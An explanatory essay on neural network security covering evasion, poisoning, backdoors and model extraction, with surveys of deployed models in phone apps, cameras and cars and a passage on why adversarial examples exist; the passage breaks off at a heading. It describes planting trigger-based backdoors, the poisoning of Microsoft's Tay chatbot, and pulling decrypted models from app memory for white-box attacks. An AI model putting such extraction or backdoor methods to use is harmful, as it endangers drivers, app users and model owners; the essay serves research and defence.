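# Why the spread of deep learning into devices, security cameras and cars made neural network security a research priority

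## How a neural network can be attacked and why its uses matter

Neural network security is the study of how adversaries can steal a neural network or make it fail, and how its makers can defend it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by hand. Deep networks, which have many layers of these numbers, came to dominate image recognition after 2012. Within a few years, phone makers were using them to recognise customers' faces, camera makers to pick out people in footage, and car makers to detect signs and pedestrians. Many researchers concluded that defending networks against adversaries had become urgent. That conclusion depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

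### What a trained network does

Each unit of a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Many units make a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (Bae, Jang and colleagues, 2018) divides work with a network into two phases, training and inference. In training, the developer repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the network processes new inputs.

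An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score, such as "stop sign". An object detector also gives positions, so for one frame of a street it returns a labeled box around each car and pedestrian it detects. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) write in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* that autonomous vehicles base their driving decisions on classifiers and detectors.

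A large network has millions of weights, and engineers cannot tell from them how it will respond to a new picture. Developers judge the network by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training, and relying on this measure has important consequences for security.

### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Some researchers use that term only for changes too small for a person to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. This broader definition suits security better because few attackers need to be subtle. The paper's scenarios cover personal devices, security cameras and cars. A thief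 tries to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone. A group of people banned from a site disguise themselves so that its face-recognition cameras miss one of them. A vandal puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations until Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. A security camera firm might similarly retrain its person detector on clips from customers. Someone who uploaded enough clips of crawling people labeled "no person" could make every camera in the product line miss a crawling burglar.

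A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Bae and colleagues class it as a form of poisoning, because an attacker can plant one through the training data. Suppose a dishonest employee at a supplier of sign classifiers for cars adds training pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". The finished network classifies ordinary signs correctly and passes its tests, because no test picture contains the square. Anyone who knows the trigger can then make the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by sticking a square of yellow tape on it.

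Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of somebody else's network. An attacker can send the network many inputs and train a new one on its outputs or, if the network runs on a phone, copy the file from the phone's storage. The owner loses exclusive use of an expensive asset, and the attacker can practise evasion attacks on the copy, which makes evading the original much easier.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

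A neural network resists some attackers and not others, so researchers state a threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) breaks this model down into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be one particular error, such as mistaking someone's face for a specific employee's, or any error at all.

Attacks are usually divided by what the attacker knows into white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the network's internal parameters, and black-box attacks, where the attacker does not. Biggio and Roli use white-box tests as a worst case, to set an upper limit on the damage. They also warn against taking "black-box" too literally. An attacker who knows that a network tells animals apart also knows roughly what pictures its makers trained it on, and that its inputs are pixels. This is often enough for a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network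 on similar data, prepares adversarial examples against the substitute, and tries them on the real target.

Academic threat models differ most from real ones in what they assume an attacker can do. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. A banned visitor trying to get past a security camera must look like a person with an uncovered face if guards are watching. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop or re-film it, as long as the match stays watchable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where the attacker's change would have to be undetectable to a human, and found no compelling case. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed small, bounded changes of roughly that sort.

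### What researchers knew by 2013

Spam filters were the first learned classifiers to face determined opponents. A typical filter gave each word a weight and blocked a message if its total was too high. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the data would not change in response to the classifier. But spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, so its performance can degrade rapidly once it is in use. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the weights. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to defeat it, an early black-box attack and a forerunner of model extraction. Meanwhile, real spammers misspelt incriminating words, padded messages with innocent ones and, from 2005, moved the text into an attached image.

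Classifiers more complicated than linear filters can also be evaded, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed with detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online 2017). Such a detector computes a score from the counts of certain keywords in the file. The attack repeatedly makes the change that lowers the score fastest, until it reaches a set limit on changes. Because removing content can break a PDF, the attacker was allowed only to add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector, and instead trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the target, did only slightly worse. Small neural networks were much harder to evade at first, mainly because their scores were flat in places, which left the search with no direction to follow. The attack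 evaded them too once it also steered towards the features of harmless files.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with changes that are hard to see. In their published examples for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning well known in image recognition in 2012, every altered picture is labeled "ostrich".

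The altered pictures also sometimes fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. When test digits were altered to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. With larger alterations, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for matching noise. These were small networks on an easy task, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products, but they made transfer attacks a serious possibility.

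Szegedy and colleagues close that paper by asking how a network that generalises so well could be so easily confused, and they do not mention attackers in that discussion. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed that linear classifiers have the same problem. Biggio and Roli complain that later authors date the whole field from 2014 and keep rediscovering what the spam researchers already knew.

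*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) cites cash machines with face recognition and Face ID on phones as recent developments that made the problem pressing. The weakness was public several years before those products, so deployment cannot explain why researchers found it, though it may well explain why they came to call it urgent.

### Accidents and attacks

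Safety concerns failures that nobody intends, while security concerns failures that somebody causes on purpose. A car may make the same error whether the wind has blown over a stop sign or a vandal has covered it, but only the second case is a security problem.

A developer can estimate how often a detector will fail by accident. He can run it on a large sample of ordinary street scenes, count the stop signs it misses, and decide whether the rate is tolerable. But that rate does not predict how often the detector will fail under attack, because an attacker can search for a rare input that causes a failure and use it as often as he likes.

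Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. When they altered digits on purpose, by roughly a sixteenth as much, the network they had targeted got none right. They suggested that such deliberately altered inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, though they lie close to nearly every picture in it. If so, a high test score is decent evidence that a network is safe under ordinary conditions but very weak evidence that it is secure against attack.

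The remedies for attacks and ordinary failures overlap more than their causes do. Gilmer and colleagues note that even when no one is attacking it, a self-driving car must cope with signs that have fallen over or were never put up, and with pedestrians who have road signs printed on their shirts. A car that handles these situations safely is also less vulnerable to some attacks.

### The case for priority

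Akhtar and Mian made the argument from deployment in 2018, and five years later Guesmi and colleagues wrote that the growing use of deep networks, above all in safety-critical applications, "heightens the urgency" of dealing with attacks. The US standards agency began its announcement of a 2025 catalogue of attacks, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with the accelerating adoption of AI systems. The introductions to the two surveys go from the spread of networks to the existence of attacks, and from there more or less directly to urgency. Spelled out, the argument needs four steps:

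1. Networks now make decisions whose errors cause harm.
2. An adversary can cause those errors on purpose.
3. Some adversary has the access and the motive, and has no easier way to the same end.
4. Ordinary security and safety engineering does not remove the weakness.

Measurements of deployment bear on step 1 only if they cover both how many devices contain a neural network and what its output controls. A network that sorts holiday photographs may have much the same design as one that unlocks a phone, but the stakes are very different. Bae and colleagues warn that an adversarial example could kill the passenger of an autonomous car, which is a plausible inference, but they do not report a case. Detectors already miss some ordinary stop signs, so a competent manufacturer will have built the rest of the car to tolerate such errors, and a mistake by the network need not make the car drive wrongly.

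There is plentiful experimental evidence on step 2, from the laboratory, physical objects and products that anyone can buy, but it matters what each experiment attacked. Guesmi and colleagues write that attacks have appeared in real-world scenarios. Their example, a printed picture that still fools a classifier under different lighting and from different angles, is a researcher's demonstration rather than a criminal attack. They also report that most research had concerned digital attacks, where the attacker edits pixels directly, and that distance, lighting and the camera make physical attacks harder. The underlying weakness remains, and theorists are still trying to explain it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

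Step 3 calls for surveys of practitioners and reports of real attacks, and critics have challenged this step most strongly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Someone who must get past both a camera and a guard will prefer a good prosthetic disguise to a pair of glasses that fools only the camera. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and that it was unclear how the standard academic threat model applied to deployed vision systems. In the related field of network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence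 that a real intruder has ever used gradients, the white-box technique behind most published attacks, to evade a detector.

Spammers, malware authors and video pirates are real adversaries of learned classifiers. They have access because they supply the input, and a motive because they profit. But they mostly face filters for messages, files and streams, so their example does not necessarily apply to cars or cameras. A lack of reported attacks also does not prove that none have happened, since the victim of a successful evasion may never learn of it.

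Step 4 concerns remedies, so the evidence for it should come from tests of defences and of whole products. Raff and colleagues think the step fails for most companies. They distinguish robustness, the network's own ability to withstand attack, from security, which includes the infrastructure around it. Robust networks cost far more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that cheaper measures are often enough. For example, cryptographic signatures on training data reduce the risk of poisoning.

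If all errors are equally serious, and ignoring the cost of training, a robust network breaks even with an ordinary one when z = A × p, where z is the accuracy the robust network gives up, A is the ordinary network's accuracy, and p is the share of its predictions that are under attack. For an ordinary network that is 95% accurate, with 1% of its predictions under attack, the robust version can lose 0.95 percentage points, down to 94.05%, and still break even.

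Some errors do more harm than others, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge, and the tolerable loss depends heavily on the difference. If an error caused by an attacker does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, their equation puts the tolerable loss at about 48 points. If the ratio stays the same but only one prediction in a million is under attack, that figure falls to about a hundredth of a point. Much of the dispute over step 4 therefore depends on p, which experiments on a network cannot measure and which has to come from the surveys and incident reports that bear on step 3.

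## Measurements of deployment in phones, home devices, cameras and cars

Phones are the easiest to study of the products that now contain neural networks, because anyone can download an Android app and inspect the code, libraries and data files inside. Some apps send the user's pictures or speech to a neural network on a server. Others include the trained network as a file, called an on-device model, and run it on the phone. This keeps private data on the phone and works without a connection, but it also gives everyone who installs the app a copy of the network.

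### Phones and apps

In 2017 Google, Facebook, Apple, Tencent and Baidu all released software for running neural networks on phones. The next year, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examined the 500 most-downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, in June and again in September. It searched the apps' libraries for traces of a deep learning framework, the ready-made software that loads and runs a network, such as the text "TF_AllocateTensor" left by Google's TensorFlow. Of the 16,500 apps collected in September, 211 used deep learning, up from 166 in June. They made up only 1.3% of the apps but accounted for 11.9% of all downloads.

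Most of these networks performed tasks that would not interest a criminal. Nearly half the apps used them to beautify photographs, and only eight used them to identify faces. But Xu and colleagues judged that 81% of the apps would not work without their networks.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, found a different mix when they included two Chinese app stores. They examined 46,753 apps and found machine learning models in 1,468 of them, or 3.1%. The share was 1.4% on Google Play and 7.3% on Tencent's store. The most common function, with 872 entries, was liveness detection, which checks that a live face and not a photograph of one is in front of the camera. Recognition of identity cards had 483 entries and recognition of bank cards had 299, although an app that used two frameworks may have been counted twice in these tallies. Errors in any of these three functions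 can let a fraudster in.

The same researchers found 1,341 apps that called models on servers run by Google, Amazon or Baidu, mostly for speech and language. They found no security-critical uses among these apps, and the security-critical tasks in their collection ran on the phone. However, they searched only for these three companies' services, so they would have missed identity checks that ran on other servers.

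Four more scans followed in *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021), *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Several of them looked only for TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite, its version for phones and other small devices.

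| Scan | Apps examined | Looking for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500, the most downloaded on Google Play | Deep learning in any common framework | 211 apps |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753, from Google Play and two Chinese stores | Machine learning in any common framework | 1,468 apps |
| Huang and colleagues | 62,822, from image-related categories on Google Play | TensorFlow Lite | 101 apps, 267 models |
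| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 Android apps | Deep learning in any common framework | 568 apps, 960 models, 245 of them distinct |
| Zhou and colleagues | 173,905, from Google Play in 2021 and 2022 | TensorFlow Lite | 674 candidate apps, 244 models |
| Wei and colleagues | 38,387 Android apps | TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite | 89 models |

The table does not show a trend, because the scans differ in which apps and frameworks they cover. The most popular apps are the most likely to contain a network, so a scan that includes less popular apps finds a smaller share, and a search for one framework misses apps that use others. Even the broad searches are incomplete. When Sun and colleagues tried their tool on 219 apps that they knew to use machine learning, it missed 30, all built on less common frameworks. They also found 109 apps that had the software to run a model but no model in the package,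 so those apps must download one after installation.

By 2026, phones could run much larger networks. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run language models of up to about 4 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits. The weights of a model that size take up about 2 gigabytes, whereas the median network in the 2018 scan needed less than 2.5 megabytes of memory.

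Apple has a model of roughly 3 billion weights that runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, and app developers can call it through the operating system. An app can therefore use a neural network without including one in its package, so the older scans of app packages may be a poor guide to phones in 2026. The newer figures describe what expensive phones can do, but it is much harder to say how many people use these models, or for what.

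A phone's owner usually controls the input and has no reason to fool her own photo editor. Identity checks are an exception. A fraudster who opens a bank account in someone else's name runs the bank's app on his own phone, so he chooses what to show the camera and may be able to practise in private. A thief with a stolen phone has the same control, but the phone limits his attempts to unlock it. In both cases, software can act on the result without anyone looking at the picture. The bank can fix a weakness quickly by publishing a new version of the app or, if the app downloads its model separately, replacing only the model.

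### Home devices and security cameras

The app scans did not cover speakers, doorbells or security cameras, and sales totals are a poor substitute. A smart speaker typically runs a small network to recognise its wake word and sends what follows to a server, so the number of speakers sold is a bad estimate of the number of complete speech recognisers in people's homes. Security cameras vary even more. Sales totals do not distinguish between a camera that runs an object detector itself, one that sends its video to a recorder, and one that supports face recognition its owner has never switched on.

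A doorbell camera points at the street, so a burglar who wants to avoid detection can decide what to wear or carry before he comes into view. If the camera detects a person, it can alert the owner, who looks at the picture and judges for herself. If it fails to detect him, she gets no alert and has no reason to look. Her check therefore protects her fairly well against false alarms but hardly at all against missed detections.

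Smart speakers respond to any voice within earshot, including one on the television. A speaker that controls a lock or a shopping account may carry out a command before anyone in the house objects. Manufacturers can usually send fixes to speakers and doorbells over the internet, but many people keep these devices long after updates stop.

The operator of a shop's or station's security camera knows almost none of the people it films. Guards may check the alerts, but operators buy automatic detection largely because guards cannot watch every screen, so a person the detector misses may well go unseen. Number-plate reading may involve no guard at all, since a car park can raise its barrier as soon as the camera reads a plate on its list. A driver can cheat such a system by copying another car's plate, which is easier than designing an adversarial example. Face recognition errors can be more serious.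 The police may stop the wrong person, especially if no officer compares the two faces first. Fixes can be slow because a camera on a closed network may have to wait for a technician.

An attacker who can alter the camera's software does not need to stand in front of it. Wei and colleagues imagine a smart camera that looks for guns and machetes. The attacker replaces its network with a backdoored one that labels a rifle as a mobile phone whenever the backdoor's trigger is in view. This requires write access to the camera, which would probably also let the attacker switch the alarm off, but a backdoor would be harder to notice.

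### Cars and driverless taxis

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and owners' manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found direct evidence of traffic sign recognition using a camera behind the windscreen for at least 13 of them. They found no such evidence for Chevrolet and Subaru, though those brands may still have had the feature.

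According to their sales table, the 13 brands sold about 10.7 million vehicles in 2023, out of 13.0 million for all 15. This is a rough upper limit on how many of the vehicles sold could read signs. The actual number must have been lower, perhaps much lower, because a brand may offer the function on only some models or as an option. Manuals don't usually describe the kind of software that reads the signs, but Wang and colleagues note that sign recognition increasingly relies on deep networks, so it is reasonable to assume that many of these systems contain one. The survey is good evidence that reading signs had become an ordinary function of new cars, but much weaker evidence about the cars already on the road, many of which are older.

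Road signs are unguarded, so anyone can put a sticker on one, and the cameras in passing cars will photograph it. In most cars, the system only shows a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver is also looking at the sign. Other cars, including some Teslas, can react to the sign automatically. Some manufacturers can send a software fix to cars wirelessly, but others need the owner to visit a garage, so cars may keep a known weakness for years.

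A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to overrule a bad reading, so the rest of the vehicle's software has to catch the error. In other respects, its operator is better placed than an ordinary car maker, because driverless taxis are far fewer than private cars with sign recognition, and a single company runs each fleet, inspects its vehicles regularly and can update or withdraw them all at once.

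Attackers can also learn less about the networks in cars than about those in many phone apps. They can extract the network itself from many apps, but Wang and colleagues point out that commercial sign recognition systems are closed and that nobody has an effective general method of reverse-engineering them. An attacker therefore has to design stickers using a public network and hope that they also work against the car's.

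### Taking networks out of apps

Developers can protect a model mainly by obfuscation, which scrambles the names and descriptions in the file to make it harder to understand, or by encryption, which makes the file unreadable without a key. In 2018 Xu and colleagues found that developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, and they considered the rest trivial to extract. The unprotected share was between 42% and 61%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

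Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, because a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it. By this standard, 602 of their 1,468 apps, or 41%, had no protection. On Google Play, 26% of the machine learning apps protected their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, the larger of the two Chinese stores in the sample. Sun and colleagues reported that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but their own counts, 4,254 out of 6,522, give 65%.

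After removing duplicates, Deng and colleagues had 245 distinct models. Of these, 177 (72%) were unprotected, 60 were encrypted or otherwise protected, and 8 used a private framework that could not run outside the app. The difference between 41% and 72% does not show that protection got worse between the two studies. Sun and colleagues counted apps in mostly Chinese stores, where many developers had bought the same encrypted models from specialist suppliers, so a popular encrypted model was counted many times rather than once.

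Encryption can't fully protect a neural network on a phone, because the app must decrypt the network before running it. Sun and colleagues wrote a tool that runs an app on the researcher's own phone and copies the decrypted network from memory just before the app discards it. They kept the tool simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no great skill. They report that it recovered models from 66% of the apps that used protection. They also report that 18 distinct models recovered this way appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, so the 66% is probably a share of the apps they ran, not of every protected app in the collection.

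Many apps share models, so a thief who steals one model may obtain the network used in dozens of products. One liveness detector appeared in 81 apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a later tool, DeMistify, which automatically extracts models and their serving code from apps, got 82.73% of the models to run.

A stronger remedy would be to keep the network inside the part of the phone's hardware that even the operating system cannot read. Sun and colleagues explain that this is difficult because software in that protected area cannot easily or efficiently reach the graphics processor, which 54% of their machine learning apps used for speed. The watermarking proposed in *THEMIS* (2025) lets an owner who finds a copy of his network in a competitor's app prove where it came from, but does not stop anyone from copying or attacking it.

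### How a copy makes a white-box attack possible

An attacker who wants to alter a picture efficiently needs the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each of the picture's numbers would move the network's score. With the network's structure and weights, he can compute the whole list in one backward calculation through the layers. If he can only submit pictures and read the scores, he has to estimate it. Many phone networks take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and each picture contains 150,528 numbers. Changing them one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single estimate, and an attack may need many estimates. Cleverer methods need far fewer queries, but they are still slower and less exact than computing the gradient directly.

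The attacker can also do this on his own computer, where nobody counts his attempts. He doesn't have to rely on transfer, because a picture that fools an exact copy of the model should also fool the victim's app, provided the app prepares the picture in the same way.

But a TensorFlow Lite file can only run a network forwards, so it cannot calculate gradients as it stands. Most app developers start with a public network and retrain its last layers for their own task, which is called fine-tuning. In 2021, Huang and colleagues used this to get around the problem. They compared the extracted models with a public catalogue and found that 43 were at least 80% similar in structure to a network in it. They then made adversarial examples with the matching public network and tried them on the app's own network.

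They tested ten of these networks, with ten pictures each and eleven attack methods, and concluded that all ten apps had been successfully attacked, meaning only that each network made some mistakes. On average, the app's network misclassified 23% of the altered pictures, compared with 7% when the attacker used a randomly chosen public network instead of the parent. A skin cancer classifier that was almost identical to its parent failed 57% of the time, while a network that assesses road conditions in Tencent's map app failed 7% of the time. These percentages are rough because each network was tested with only ten pictures, but similarity to the parent correlated strongly with failure under attack.

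Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, improved the method by retraining the parent to imitate the app's network on one class of pictures, then using this closer imitation to make the adversarial examples. The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps, or 71.7%, including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs. All 53 apps used fine-tuned networks, which the method was designed to attack, so the result does not estimate the share of all apps that are vulnerable.

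Deng and colleagues used a broader sample and got a much lower figure. Standard attack methods worked directly on only 16 of their 245 models, or 6.5%. Much of the difficulty lay in finding out how the app resizes and adjusts a picture before passing it to the network, and what each output number means. This information is often in the app's code rather than the model file. When the researchers built a tool to work it out automatically, and trained substitutes for the networks they could not load, attacks worked on 116 models, or 47%. They also found that storing the weights with less precision, as many phone apps do to save space, made attacks somewhat less successful.

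In 2024 Zhou and colleagues removed the restriction on gradients by converting TensorFlow Lite files into an intermediate format called ONNX, and then into PyTorch, a framework that researchers use for training. Existing converters worked on only 16 of 244 models. The failures had a few common causes, such as operations designed for phone processors that PyTorch does not support, and after fixing these the team could convert 92.6% of the models. Attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time with the converted networks, compared with 10.23% with substitute networks, and the changes to the pictures were a hundred times smaller. This is the best evidence that having the model file helps an attacker, and it suggests that the earlier studies, which all worked around the missing gradients, underestimated the danger from a stolen model.

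Researchers have done little to make on-device networks resist such attacks. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with intellectual property theft. General defences such as adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples, could in principle also apply to phones, so the gap may be smaller than these counts suggest. Still, the review's findings fit the scans, in which developers who protected their models seem to have worried mainly about competitors.

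### Exposure is not attack

In all of these studies, the researchers controlled both the stolen copy and the pictures they fed to it. An attacker with the same copy would still have to get an altered picture into someone else's network. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device models, consider this the less practical part of most published attacks, because users normally decide what their phones photograph. They consider getting access to the model more practical, because anyone can install the app, although custom encryption and private frameworks can still make extraction hard.

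The skin cancer app is an example. An attacker may have a perfect copy of its network and a method that fools it more often than not, but the patient takes the photograph herself, on her own phone. To interfere, he would need to break into the phone, and then he could change the diagnosis on the screen without an adversarial example. Backdoors face a similar obstacle. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts the network from a traffic sign app, adds a backdoor, reassembles the app and sticks the trigger on road signs. This attack works only if drivers install his version.

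Their objection is much weaker for identity checks, where the attacker is the user and supplies the picture. It also does not apply to road signs or doorbells, since a stranger can reach what the camera sees, but he usually lacks a copy of the network. Liveness detection on phones is unusual because one person has the network and also controls its input. It was also the most common function that Sun and colleagues found. If on-device models support the case for making neural network security a research priority, liveness detection is probably the best example.

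Even so, the scans count only opportunities for attack, which do not determine p, the share of a network's predictions that are under attack. A bank whose liveness detector anyone can copy might face thousands of adversarial examples a day or none, and only the bank's own fraud records could show which.

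## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

Step 2 of the case for priority is that an adversary can cause errors on purpose. Researchers have tested this mostly by changing the pixel values in a digital image and feeding the result directly to a network. Someone who had copied a model from a phone and controlled its input could do much the same. The experiments leave little doubt that ordinary networks fail under such attacks. They also bear on step 4, because researchers have spent more than ten years trying to remove the weakness through training.

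### Why small changes work

Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. An attacker adds a second list, δ, to get the altered picture x + δ. In most laboratory work, x + δ counts as an adversarial example if the network labels x correctly, labels x + δ wrongly, and δ is small. The usual limit on the size of δ, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, lets the attacker change every number, but none by more than ε. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. This definition is narrower than the one Gilmer and colleagues prefer, but anyone can check whether an attack satisfies it.

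After researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013, some blamed the complicated, non-linear behaviour of deep networks. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed linear behaviour instead. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. If an attacker changes the inputs by δ, the score becomes w·x + w·δ. When no input can change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε × sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

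A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs. If each has a weight of size 0.05 and the attacker changes each by ε = 0.01 so that the effects add up, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 75. If the attacker moves each input up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.2. The aligned change shifts the score √150,528, or about 388, times as much, although both methods change each input by the same amount.

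How much a shift of 75 matters depends on the scores of ordinary pictures. If the signs of the weights were random and the pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an unaltered picture would typically score about 11 above or below zero, so a shift of 75 would be far larger than the score itself. Trained weights are not random, and a real classifier's scores may be further from zero. But the total shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

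Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear near the picture and used its gradient in place of w. Their fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error, and it finds all these directions with a single backward calculation. With ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits despite the large ε, because the images are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87% of altered images with ε = 0.1.

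*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a rival. The linear approximation has clear limits. Akhtar and Mian cite a test on large photographs in which the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε, the size of the change, rose from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. A linear classifier should have done much worse as the change grew sixteenfold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions of picture space within which a network is exactly linear. It found that an adversarial example lay many regions away from the original picture, and that the attack's direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. The linear explanation therefore accounts well for how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but a deep network is not one linear function,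 even close to a picture.

### Features that people do not see

The linear argument does not explain what networks have learned from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people cannot see. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that agreement by making the worst permitted change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

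In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, choosing the new labels at random, then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all the pictures in each class were given the label of one particular other class, so everything a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that are useful for recognising real cats.

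Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the model and hoped that better training methods would one day make less linear networks practical. Ilyas and colleagues attributed it to the data and the goal of training, so in their view any accurate classifier will tend to have the weakness unless its makers penalise it for using non-robust features. To support this, they built a second training set that contained mainly the features used by an already robust network. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust network.

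But the accounts are largely compatible. A pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels is both a non-robust feature and a case of small changes adding up, and weights learned from data reflect patterns in that data. The mislabelling experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are just accidents of a particular network.

The experiment does not show that all adversarial perturbations are features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. Visible and invisible features are also not fully separate. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some small patterns that look meaningless are entangled with larger ones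 that people recognise.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer, geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it was, for example, a cat. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose pictures each contain 3,072 numbers, the images varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

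If the inputs that a network classifies as "cat" spread out in nearly every direction, some of them must lie close to any picture of a dog. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in place of the real sets, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set grew to fill every dimension. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, consistent with the theory. This correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness, since it could instead be a result of robust training. Even in the most robust of the 18, the dimension was far from that of real photographs.

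### Attacks that transfer

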